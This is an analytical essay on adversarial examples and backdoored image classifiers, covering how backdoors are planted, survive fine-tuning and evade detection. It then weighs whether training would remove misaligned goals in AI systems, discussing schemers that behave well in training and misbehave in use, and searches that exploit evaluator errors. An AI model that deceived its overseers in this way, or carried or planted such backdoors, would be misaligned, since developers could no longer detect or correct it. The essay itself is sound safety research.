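An adversarially trained classifier can also make errors when the attack uses a different norm from the one used in training. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change a single colour value by 0.5, which is 16 times the L∞ budget of 8/255. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than three times the L2 budget. Each budget allows perturbations that the other excludes, so training on one doesn't cover all the perturbations allowed by the other.

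The MNIST network seemed to be an exception, because PGD with L2 budgets as large as 4.5 left it fairly accurate. In 2018, Lukas Schott and colleagues tested it with a wider range of attacks, including some that need no gradients, and found it highly vulnerable to L2 perturbations. Its first layer had learned to round pixels towards black or white. This rounding doesn't protect against large changes to a few pixels, and it hides the gradients that PGD needs.

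Daniel Kang and colleagues studied this kind of transfer more systematically in 2019, on a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They tested adversarially trained networks against 32 attacks of five types, including elastic distortions of the picture and changes to its JPEG compression. Robustness to one type of attack often helped against another, but sometimes it made the network more vulnerable to the other type.

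Developers can train a network on several types of perturbation at once, but they must still list those types in advance. In 2019 experiments by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, networks trained this way resisted each type less well than networks trained on that type alone. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable in a simple statistical task.

### A repaired cause or a treated symptom

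Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training corrects what makes networks fragile or only suppresses the errors that the training attack can find. The best evidence that it corrects the cause comes from Tsipras and colleagues, who plotted the gradient of the loss for each pixel to see what the networks respond to. For ordinary networks the gradient looked like random noise, while for adversarially trained ones it followed the object's edges. When they attacked the adversarially trained networks with much larger changes to the image, the altered images began to look like the wrong class to people too.

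Guy Gaziv and others found in 2023 that small perturbations mislead people more easily when they are made to attack a robust network, as Bartoldson and colleagues report. This suggests that robust networks and people rely on some of the same features, as we would expect if training had removed many non-robust ones. Networks trained on ten-step PGD also keep most of their robustness under AutoAttack, which includes a search without gradients, so the benefit extends beyond the attack used in training.

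However, some of this resemblance to human vision may be a side effect. A network that has to ignore small changes can only respond to larger patterns, which are easier for people to see. Its gradients could therefore look meaningful even if it used those patterns quite differently from a person. The study of invalid images also has a selection effect, because a perturbation that fools a very robust network has to be unusually strong and is therefore more likely to mislead people as well.

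Other findings suggest that adversarial training fixes the problem only superficially. In robust overfitting, the network becomes more robust around its training images but less robust around new ones, which looks more like memorising the regions around the training images than learning better features. Salvatore and colleagues showed that even a network with 71% robust accuracy confidently assigns unrecognisable images to most classes. The main directions in which these images vary match those of real photographs barely better than chance.

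The evidence best fits the view that adversarial training is a partial repair. It changes which features a network relies on, but mainly as far as needed to resist the perturbations chosen for training. If it corrected the underlying cause, robustness should carry over to kinds of perturbation not used in training. Kang and colleagues found that it does so only unevenly.

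## Backdoors: vulnerabilities planted by training

A *backdoor* is a weakness that somebody plants in a network by tampering with its training data, training procedure or weights. The network then gives a chosen response to a chosen trigger, such as a sticker or a faint pattern. Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, because both let an attacker change a network's answer by changing the image. But adversarial examples need no such tampering, and further training affects the two weaknesses differently.

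### A sticky note on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays somebody else to train a network or downloads a finished one. The customer accepts the network if it is accurate enough on images held back for testing. A dishonest trainer can pass this test. Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign network that lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs, but classified a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit sign. The customer's test images don't contain the trigger, so high accuracy on them doesn't rule out a backdoor.

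In this plain case, backdoors and adversarial examples differ on four points.

| | Adversarial example | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker optimise? | The image, with the weights fixed | The weights, usually by way of the training data |
| Who intends the weakness? | Nobody, although an attacker may exploit it | Whoever plants it |
| Does one pattern work on all images? | Usually not, so the attacker computes a new one for each image | Usually yes |
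| Did the training data contain the pattern? | Not as an attack, though it may exploit a non-robust feature of the data | Usually yes, together with the attacker's label |

Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers solved the problem of adversarial inputs, because a network is supposed to recognise particular properties of an image and respond to them.

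### Cases that blur the line

Universal perturbations resemble triggers because a single pattern changes a network's predictions on most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* describes a search that computes such a pattern by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change the network's prediction, the search adds the smallest change that does, then brings the pattern back within the size limit. With an L∞ limit of 10/255, patterns computed separately for six ordinary ImageNet networks changed each network's predictions on 78% to 94% of the 50,000 validation images, none of which the search had used. A search on just 500 images, fewer than one per class, found a pattern that changed more than 30% of one network's predictions.

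Each network has many such patterns. Five searches through the same pictures in different orders found five patterns that were nearly perpendicular to one another. Some patterns also work on other networks. One made for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of the answers of each of the other five networks tested. But nobody planted these patterns, and the attacker in these experiments didn't choose the new label. The networks mostly assigned the altered pictures to a few classes that seem to occupy large regions of image space.

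Other patterns do make clean networks predict a class of the attacker's choice. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models, 40 of them image classifiers, for patterns like those in published backdoor attacks and found 315, with at least one in every model. Tools designed to detect planted backdoors found at most 65. One patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made an ordinary ImageNet network assign 93.82% of the validation images to a single target class. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6% of the picture.

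Tao and colleagues call these patterns "natural backdoors" and attribute them mainly to the composition of the training data. They report that retraining designed to harden a model removes the kinds they studied and lowers accuracy by less than two percent. Ordinary adversarial training has little effect on them, because the patterns may exceed its perturbation budget.

Tao and colleagues' patterns satisfy the third point of the comparison, and may partly satisfy the fourth if they come from something in the data. Only intention then clearly separates them from planted triggers, and intention cannot be reliably detected from a dataset. To illustrate this, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, added hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network was then biased towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture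 of something else. They planted this association, but a dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats would have looked much the same. Unaltered datasets contain similar associations. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet network answer "tennis ball", and on CIFAR-10, antlers make other animals more likely to be classified as deer.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect backdoors without making assumptions about the data or the attack. Existing defences variously assume that

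- altered images form a separate group in the network's internal representation,
- the trigger is small or has some other known structure,
- altered images do not help the network classify clean ones, or
- the clean data contain enough common features to outweigh the altered images.

An attacker who knows which assumption a defence relies on can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues propose instead to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If g(k) is the average output of networks trained on exactly k images with a given feature, measured on other images with that feature, then the feature's strength is

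s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such image. Their method removes the training images that contain the strongest feature. If the planted trigger isn't the strongest, some other feature would serve an attacker better, so there is no reason to flag the planted one first. But the method can also remove images with an innocent feature, as one would expect if the two are indistinguishable.

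This argument is about detection, and it doesn't follow that further training affects the two in the same way. Clean data reinforce the association between antlers and deer because they include new photographs of deer with antlers. But they neither reinforce nor contradict a response to an artificial pattern that never occurs in them.

### Why clean images rarely correct a trigger

Suppose that one ReLU unit in a network recognises the trigger. It receives a list of values z from the previous layer, and its output is

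h = max(0, w · z − b),

where w contains the unit's weights and b is its threshold. The network adds a · h to the score of the attacker's class. With the trigger in the picture, let w · z = 3, b = 2 and a = 10, so that h is 1 and the score rises by 10. On clean images, w · z stays below 2 and h is zero.

If s is the score of the attacker's class and L the loss, the gradient for a is

∂L/∂a = (∂L/∂s) · h,

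which is zero on every clean image because h is zero. The gradients for w and b are zero too, since a small change in either leaves the unit switched off. Any number of clean images can therefore pass through the network without changing this unit, however large the loss on them is. The problem is more severe than it was for adversarial examples in ordinary training, where the gradient was small because the network was already confident.

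However, the unit depends on earlier layers that the network also uses to classify clean images. Training on clean images changes those layers, which changes the values that reach the unit when the trigger is present. If w · z falls by a fifth, from 3 to 2.4, the unit adds only 4 to the score. If it falls by a third, the unit stays off and the backdoor is gone. But w · z could just as well rise by a fifth, and the unit would add 16. The loss on clean images favours neither outcome, so any erosion of the backdoor is a side effect that might not occur.

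Weight decay also acts on silent units. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, plain gradient descent multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, even when its gradient is zero. At a decay strength of 0.0005, a thousand steps with a learning rate of 0.01 reduce a from 10 to 9.95, but ten thousand steps with a learning rate of 0.1 reduce it to about 6.1. A short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate therefore hardly affects such a unit, while a long run at a high learning rate may weaken it considerably.

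Real backdoors are usually spread over many units, some of which also respond to clean images, so they should be easier to disturb than this one. Experiments are needed to measure how much they fade in practice.

### Attack success before and after fine-tuning

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of test images carrying the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class. Gu and colleagues used a simpler measure, the drop in accuracy when the trigger is present, after retraining their backdoored network for American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones. The trigger lowered accuracy on the Swedish signs by 25% on average. A summary of *BadNets* (2017) gives the accuracy on clean images as 74.9% and describes a common form of retraining that updates only the final, fully connected layers. This is a weak test of whether a backdoor survives training, because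 it leaves the earlier layers as the attacker trained them.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports a test in which the defender fine-tuned the fully connected layers, the only layers containing backdoors, on clean images for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. The defender had about 500 images for CIFAR-10, 730 for house numbers and 390 for traffic signs. The table gives attack success before and after fine-tuning.

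| Network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | above 99% throughout | 75.5% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 4.9% |
| Vision transformer | above 99% throughout | 95.5% → 63.6% | 70.8% → 56.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% → 40.3% | fell to 3.1% | 60.8% → 21.9% |

The same procedure removed nearly all of the effect in some cases and none in others. The number of clean images doesn't explain the pattern. The small convolutional network lost almost all of its backdoor with 390 images of traffic signs but kept it with 730 images of house numbers, although the tasks were different.

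Clean accuracy did not reliably indicate whether the backdoor had been removed. On CIFAR-10, one epoch of fine-tuning raised the small convolutional network's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the 80.2% of a network without a backdoor, but attack success was still above 99%. A developer could easily have taken the rise in accuracy as a sign that fine-tuning had repaired the network.

More elaborate fine-tuning does much better, at least at first. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested several defences, including three that fine-tune all the weights on clean images in ways intended to disrupt a backdoor. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, these three reduced attack success from 96–100% to less than 6% for each of four types of trigger.

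A backdoor can also be harder to remove when fewer of the original training images were altered. Earlier work had found that most defences fail when the share of altered images is extremely low, so Min and colleagues avoided such shares and used 5% or 10% in most experiments. Even at 1%, they left out one type of trigger for this reason.

Neither set of results isolates the effect of the learning rate. Min and colleagues lowered it for some defences on larger datasets to preserve clean accuracy, but a lower rate probably also preserves more of the backdoor.

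### Backdoors that return

A low attack success rate after fine-tuning could mean that the backdoor is gone or merely suppressed. To find out which, Min and colleagues trained the repaired networks for another five epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. For comparison, they trained two other networks on the same images. One had never had a backdoor, and the other had been repaired under ideal conditions, by fine-tuning it on images with the true trigger and their correct labels.

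The table shows attack success for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 whose original training data contained 5% altered images. Ranges cover the three fine-tuning defences.

| Trigger | After the defence | After five more epochs | Never backdoored, same five epochs | Repaired with the true trigger, same five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in one corner | 0.8–2.1% | 100% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Noise blended into the picture | 0.8–5.8% | 78.9–100% | 8.1% | 4.9% |
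| Faint pattern that varies by image | 0.6–4.8% | 72.2–94.0% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Trigger planted without changing labels | 0.4–3.1% | 90.4–99.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The network that had never had a backdoor hardly learned one from so few images, so the repaired networks must have kept something that made relearning easy. Min and colleagues used only five images with the corner patch because a clean network would have started to learn the trigger from ten.

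Backdoors did not always return this strongly. On a ResNet-50, one defence limited attack success to 17.9% for the corner patch, and another limited it to 18.0% for the trigger planted without changing labels. The corresponding figures for a ResNet-50 that had never had a backdoor were 4.1% and 4.4%. The test also requires somebody to reintroduce the trigger, which further training on clean data alone would not do.

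Min and colleagues looked for the remaining traces by mixing the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁.

The mixture is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored network at t = 0. For the ordinary defences, attack success typically rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. For the network repaired with the true trigger, attack success was still 2% or less at that point and rose only when the backdoored share exceeded about 80%. The ordinary defences had therefore left the network closer to the backdoored one than repair with the true trigger did.

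They used this finding to design a better defence. It computes each training gradient at a point slightly nearer to the backdoored network, where the response to the trigger is stronger. It uses reconstructed triggers because a defender normally lacks the real one. After the same retraining test, average attack success on CIFAR-10 was between 3.7% and 5.0%, depending on the network and the share of altered images. Clean accuracy was about two percentage points lower than before the repair.

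A suppressed backdoor can also respond to an adversarial perturbation. When Min and colleagues added perturbations of up to 16/255 to images that already carried the trigger, attack success on the repaired networks rose by about 66 percentage points on average. The same perturbations had little effect on clean networks or on images without the trigger. This selectivity is partly by design. An earlier version of the attack also misled clean networks, as ordinary adversarial examples would, so Min and colleagues changed the search to prevent that. The result still shows that a repaired network can have weaknesses that a clean one lacks.

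Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant in a published image model until a user fine-tunes it.

The repair that used the true trigger fits the gradient argument. Images with the trigger activate the units that respond to it, so training on those images with correct labels produces gradients that directly change those units. Adversarial training works similarly, by including the attack in the loss. But a developer can use the network itself to search for adversarial perturbations, whereas someone else chose the trigger and may have kept it secret.

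### What cryptography can hide

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, it is possible to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can reveal. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can change any input slightly to get a different answer.

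One theorem shows that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored version whose classifiers nobody can efficiently tell from honest ones by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they exist. Without the backdoor's key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the honest and backdoored classifiers disagree, and seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from an inspector who can examine how the classifier works.

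A second theorem covers inspectors who see everything, including the weights and the training data, but only for a much narrower class of models. These models have a single hidden layer, with random weights that training never changes and cosine units instead of the usual ReLUs. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for random ReLU networks under a different hardness assumption. In the cosine networks, anyone who sees one image before and after the attacker alters it can activate the backdoor on other inputs.

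These results also limit what anyone can verify about adversarial examples. Even if a future training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test of its answers would distinguish it from a robust one. By contrast, finding ordinary adversarial examples requires no key, so anyone with access to the network can search for them.

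Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network has a version, of similar size and one layer deeper, that gives the same answer to every input but cannot be changed by further training with gradient descent, because its gradient is zero for every loss. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, arranged so that a small change to any single weight leaves every answer the same. Image classifiers are not normally built this way, and a developer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that its loss never changed. The theorem therefore shows that a backdoor can survive unlimited gradient descent, but it does not show that backdoors in ordinary classifiers do.

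The backdoors in the first theorem usually persist because clean inputs never activate them, so the relevant gradients vanish, as they did for the single ReLU unit. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether gradient descent removes the backdoors that stay hidden even from an inspector with full access.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the cryptographic approach to modern image classifiers (ResNet-18 and vision transformers) and tests the backdoors against fine-tuning, both alone and combined with the removal of units. In a related paper, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, fine-tuning reduced attack success to 3.1% in one network but left it above 99% in others, so a backdoor that is hard to detect isn't necessarily hard to remove. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor, which averages the classifier's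 answers over many noisy copies of the input. It works only if the attacker's changes are much smaller than the noise, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

An attacker who can tamper only with training data is also limited in what they can hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose triggers follow a secret rule that reaches the network only through the labels of altered training examples. If training on those examples teaches the network the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant this way. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. The theorem does not apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which an attacker plants through the weights or the random numbers used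 in training.

Kaneko proves that a defender can reconstruct the rule, but not that the defender can detect or remove the backdoor. The defender must also already have representative examples of the trigger. With such examples, a developer could fine-tune on the trigger with correct labels, which was the most reliable repair in Min and colleagues' experiments. A developer who has only clean images does not have these examples.

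## The argument that training would remove misaligned behaviour

Developers fix many faults in AI systems by training them further, so one might expect further training to remove misaligned behaviour too, meaning behaviour that pursues something the developers didn't intend. Adversarial examples are a natural test of this reasoning because ordinary training usually doesn't remove them. Stanislav Fort titled an essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*. But misclassifying a photograph is very different from having aims of one's own, so the comparison is most useful for identifying which steps of the argument are unreliable.

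### A disagreement on LessWrong

The comparison came up in 2023 in the comments on *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a post by the user simon on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI alignment and related topics. The post is about large language models, which learn to predict the next token of a text (a word or part of a word). In it, simon accepted that a model might imitate a character with dangerous goals if the text called for one. But simon thought the model was unlikely to have a separate underlying goal that made it depart from the best prediction, because training had optimised every part of it for prediction.

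A commenter objected that an AI whose real aim was to make paperclips would also predict tokens well if it expected gradient descent to destroy it otherwise. The commenter also mentioned adversarial examples in image recognisers. simon thought that people train such examples in "explicitly and intentionally", and that they would not last through substantial further training. simon argued that gradient descent would also train out any willingness to sacrifice accuracy on a few tokens now to take over the world later.

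The commenter answered that normally trained networks have adversarial examples, and that the search for these examples is what resembles training. simon then explained that the word had seemed to mean something like backdoors. People do plant backdoors on purpose, as simon described, but many backdoors survive fine-tuning on clean images.

The mistake about image classifiers doesn't refute the claim about goals, which others have defended without relying on it. In 2023, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that gradient descent would make an AI less likely to secretly plan to kill people, because it could turn the circuits behind such a plan into circuits that improve performance. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope's advice for avoiding unwanted values is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." One reader replied that this advice assumes developers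 are trying to build an aligned system.

### Four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Gradient descent lowers the loss on the inputs used in training.
2. Misaligned behaviour raises the loss on those inputs.
3. The behaviour occurs often enough in training for gradient descent to act on it.
4. Correcting the behaviour where it occurs also removes the disposition, the tendency to behave the same way on other inputs.

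The first premise mostly holds for image classifiers. But gradient descent only makes small changes to the weights, and in principle a network could be built so that no small change helps. The commenter's example was a network that runs an encrypted program. Any small change would turn the whole computation into nonsense, so gradient descent could not remove the unwanted part while keeping the useful part. simon conceded that a goal could persist this way. Similarly, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a network can have a gradient of zero for every loss. Neither construction is likely to arise by itself in ordinary training, and the commenter acknowledged this about encryption.

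The second premise holds for the errors, but not always for their causes. If a training set contained an attacked image with its correct label, the network's wrong answer would raise the loss. But the non-robust feature that makes the attack possible lowers the loss on ordinary images, so training strengthens it. Training can strengthen misaligned behaviour in the same way. If human raters tend to prefer answers that flatter them, a model trained on their ratings lowers its loss by flattering, and more of the same training makes it flatter them more. Pope's advice applies to this case only if the developers can recognise a bad action.

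The third premise fails most clearly. Ordinary training sets contain almost no images altered to mislead the network's current weights, so errors on such images contribute almost nothing to the loss.

Adversarial training supplies these images, so it tests the fourth premise. A network trained on universal perturbations remained vulnerable to newly computed ones. Training on fresh PGD images at every step works far better, but even the best networks trained this way fail on many test images.

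| Premise | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent lowers the loss on training inputs | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |
| The fault raises that loss | Holds for errors, fails for useful non-robust features | Holds, because the loss includes the attack |
| The fault occurs often enough in training | Fails | Holds for the perturbations that the attack can find |
| Correcting instances removes the disposition | Hardly arises, since there are no instances to correct | Holds only in part |

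Adversarial examples therefore show that gradient descent doesn't remove every fault in a network, though it may still remove faults that occur often in training and substantially increase the loss. A defender of the argument has to show that misaligned behaviour would be this kind of fault.

### How rare a failure has to be to escape training

Suppose that a system fails on a share p of all inputs, and that training uses N inputs drawn independently from the same source. The probability that at least one failure occurs in training is

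1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

If p is one in a billion and N is ten million, pN is 0.01 and the probability is about 1%. In a trillion later uses, the expected number of failures is 10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000.

| Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in ten million training inputs | Expected failures in a trillion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | almost 100% | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 63% | 100,000 |
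| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 1 |
| 1 in 10¹⁶⁹ | practically zero | practically zero |

Testing has the same limitation. If developers try ten million inputs and see no failure, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in ten million. That still allows about 300,000 failures in a trillion uses.

One occurrence in training may not be enough to correct the fault either. If each training step averages the gradient over 1,000 inputs, a single pass through ten million inputs takes 10,000 steps. A failure that occurs once affects the average in only one of those steps, where its gradient is one of the 1,000 averaged.

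Ten million inputs is a small number for a language model, though. Developers train the largest models on trillions of tokens, and a failure that occurs once per billion tokens would occur about 10,000 times in ten trillion. This supports simon's argument, as long as ordinary text gives the model a chance to fail in that way.

The behaviour people worry about most may require an opportunity that is rare in training, such as unmonitored access to a company's servers. Suppose a system misuses one such opportunity in a thousand. If opportunities make up one in a billion training inputs but one in a thousand inputs in use, the overall failure rate is 10⁻¹² in training and 10⁻⁶ in use. Ten million training inputs would then almost certainly contain no failures, while a trillion uses would contain about a million. The formula above assumes that training and use are alike, but in this example the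 difference between them matters more than the number of training inputs.

The commenter on LessWrong similarly distinguished a rate of one in 10⁹, at which an AI would occasionally come across such an input, from one in 10⁵⁰⁰, at which it never would. Whether extremely rare failures matter, however, depends on whether anything searches for them. The rate in the bottom row of the table is about the rate at which random noise would cause errors in the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, yet an attacker who follows the gradient finds an error in a single step. *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* (2016) credits Goodfellow with the same observation, that adversarial examples are unlikely to occur naturally but matter where somebody is trying to fool the system.

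### Why image errors may be a poor guide to goals

AlexNet had no goal when it classified altered pictures as ostriches. As simon put it in the same exchange, the output of an adversarial example is wrong, but not in an optimised way. Seriously harmful behaviour would usually take many steps that fit together. If a system made unrelated errors in one of every billion actions, the chance of twenty in a row would be 10⁻¹⁸⁰, and those twenty would still have to add up to a plan. A scheme would therefore need a common cause, such as a goal that influences every step.

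A goal of this kind also seems much harder to acquire than a vulnerability to small perturbations. Networks with random weights already have adversarial examples, so training doesn't have to create them. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described an AI that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue a different goal later, and listed what it would need. Its goal would have to extend beyond the next change to its weights. It would also have to understand that training selects for something other than this goal, and expect the threat of modification to end at some point. simon asked how gradient descent would ever produce such an AI, since at some stage it would have to add all these extra computations to a gradually improving predictor even though they don't improve the predictions.

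For models that learn from a fixed body of text, simon gave a further reason for doubt. A model's predictions don't change the text that comes next, so making a worse prediction now can't make later ones easier. Training therefore never rewards a model for planning beyond the next token.

Gradient descent also pushes against misbehaviour that occurs frequently during training. Suppose a language model mispredicts one token in a million to further some other aim, and each misprediction adds 10 to the loss on that token. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, too little to notice on a chart. But a trillion training tokens would include a million of these mispredictions, and each would produce a gradient that pushes the weights away from the behaviour. Ordinary training does not push against errors on adversarial examples in this way.

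Some people have tried to settle the matter by counting possibilities. The commenter pointed out that there are few ways to predict the next token well but many goals an AI could have. simon answered that there are far more ways to carry out most computations without real-world goals than with them. In 2024, Belrose and Pope criticised counting arguments in general. Far more functions fit a training set and fail on new data than fit it and succeed, so the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalise. This is a good reason not to infer a misaligned goal just from the number of possible ones. But adversarial examples make it less reassuring, because networks that generalise very well to ordinary test images still misclassify images that are almost identical to them.

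### Could training produce the goal in the first place?

The commenter proposed one way misaligned behaviour might survive training. A model could come to imitate two characters in parallel, with a switch that selects between their answers. One character is a paperclip maximiser posing as a language model, and the part of the network that imitates it has learned some useful patterns that the rest lacks. Training then refines this part because its answers are good. The commenter called this vague speculation and offered it only to show that nobody has ruled such paths out.

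simon replied that gradient descent would keep the useful patterns and cut out the paperclip maximising. The commenter's answer was that the same neurons might do both jobs, that large networks have neurons to spare, and that a goal which hardly ever affects the output produces hardly any gradient. After this, simon conceded that an underlying goal might persist if it came to exist, but not that it would come to exist. That is a substantial concession, since the original claim was that training would remove such a goal. The remaining disagreement is about how goals arise, and adversarial examples are little evidence on that question in either direction.

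Another participant thought that strong abilities require goals. On this view, a system that finds the best move in a chess position must search through possibilities internally, and the loss restricts what that search outputs but not the goal it serves. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but people mostly pursue other things, such as reputation and kindness, that used to help them do so. simon thought that any such search inside a language model would come to serve next-token prediction, since that is all training rewards.

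Late in the discussion, however, simon described an exception. A model might follow the training goal honestly on almost every input but depart from it strategically on a few, because its goal differs slightly from the intended one in circumstances that training hardly covered. simon considered this unlikely, but thought it might be the most likely way for the argument to fail seriously. Such a case closely resembles an adversarial example, except that the rare input triggers competent planning instead of a wrong label.

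A small error may be enough to start such planning. A language model needs some ability to plan in order to predict text by people who plan, and simon agreed that an unusual input could activate that ability at the wrong time. For example, an assistant might mistake one message for an instruction from its owner and then carry it out over twenty steps. Only the first step is an error, so the chance of this happening is far higher than 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

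In a footnote, simon restricted the argument about fixed text to models trained offline by a single optimisation process, and expressed less confidence about systems that learn by interacting with the world. Developers now routinely train language models by reinforcement learning on long tasks. Early actions in these tasks affect later inputs and the final reward, so the training rewards planning ahead.

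### When the system does the searching

Errors that would never turn up by chance can still matter if an AI system's own search finds them, even without a human attacker. Zack Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, considers a system that uses a learned function to score how good actions are, then searches for the action with the highest score. A function that is almost always right on natural inputs isn't safe to use this way, because the search produces unnatural inputs.

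Suppose that the evaluator is wrong about one plan in a million, and that each of these mistakes gives a terrible plan a higher score than any good plan gets. A system that picks the best of 100 random plans has a 0.01% chance of coming across a mistake. If it considers ten million plans, it can expect to come across ten, and the chance of finding at least one is

1 − e^(−10) ≈ 99.995%.

It will then choose a terrible plan almost every time, although the evaluator is right about 99.9999% of plans. If the system can also follow the evaluator's gradient, it may find mistakes too rare to turn up in a random sample. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues saw a milder version of this with language models, whose answers at first improved and then got worse as they were selected more strongly by a learned score.

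When the evaluator is trained only on natural plans, its training data don't include the plans it misjudges, just as ordinary training sets don't include attacked images. Training therefore doesn't correct those mistakes, although the original argument would lead developers to expect it to. The system can find the misjudged plans just by searching for the highest score, as its developers built it to do, without a hidden goal or any wish to deceive.

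One way to avoid this problem is not to build systems like this. In 2022, Alex Turner argued that an agent which cares about something in the world has no reason to look for inputs that fool its own judgement. A person who wants diamonds doesn't look for the most convincing fake. If future systems make decisions this way, errors in their judgement matter much less, because nothing searches for them. But Turner's argument doesn't cover training that rewards high scores from a learned evaluator, because the training process then searches for the evaluator's errors.

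The other way is to make the evaluator robust. Davis recalls a 2018 disagreement about this between the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learned, of the kind adversarial examples expose, and did not think any feasible amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying all perturbed images correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both.

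The evidence from images so far fits neither prediction fully. Larger networks and more images raised robust accuracy, as Christiano expected, but the trend that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted levels off below 100%. Davis is cautiously optimistic because of the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, who trained networks on perturbations with L2 lengths of up to 10 and then attacked them with lengths of up to 30. For comparison, two different ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. The altered pictures also changed what people saw when they viewed them for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of length 30 had no effect. This suggests that the squiggles are at least partly removable.

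It is harder to see how adversarial training would work for plans. A commenter on Davis's essay noted that it needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and correct labels for the results. For photographs, developers assume that any image within a small distance of a cat photograph still shows a cat. They cannot assume the same of plans, because changing one line can make a good plan disastrous. If the search is powerful enough, it may also be impossible to say in advance what kinds of plan it will consider. Developers could ask people to judge each new plan, but this is slow and expensive. People can also misjudge inputs that a powerful search has selected, as the altered pictures of Gaziv and colleagues showed on a small scale.

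### Misbehaviour that waits until training is over

An AI system that can distinguish training from use could misbehave often and still never do so in training. Suppose it misbehaves whenever it concludes that it is in use, and wrongly concludes this on one training input in a billion. Its failure rate in use is close to 100%, but there is only a 1% chance that ten million training inputs include any failures. The third premise then does not hold, even though the misbehaviour is common in use.

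This also affects simon's claim that gradient descent would remove any willingness to sacrifice tokens. In 2023, Joe Carlsmith examined the case of a schemer, an AI that performs well in training as a way to gain power later. Training penalises a model that gives up reward now for something later, but a schemer gives up no reward during training, so simon's argument does not apply to it. Hubinger and colleagues had already argued that training would do little to change such a system's goal once it performs well, since many different goals would lead to the same good performance.

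A patient system has to work out on each input whether to cooperate, which uses some capacity that gradient descent could put to better use. simon thought that training would remove such a wasteful process, and Belrose and Pope's claim about circuits rests on the same idea. The argument is more promising here than for a simple backdoor, because reasoning about whether to cooperate would be active all the time, while a backdoor unit responds only to its trigger. Changing the weights behind that reasoning would therefore usually affect the output. How strong this pressure would be in a large network is unknown. Carlsmith counted the extra reasoning that scheming requires among the reasons for comfort, but still put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% if developers used standard methods to train goal-directed AIs capable of it.

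simon also argued that a check for being in training has no reason to come into existence under gradient descent. That may be right for a check that serves no other purpose. But a model can learn what training and testing look like because this helps it predict text about AI or do well on its tasks, and researchers have since found that language models can often tell when somebody is testing them. Using this knowledge to misbehave would still require a goal that benefits from it, so the ability makes patient misbehaviour possible without making it likely.

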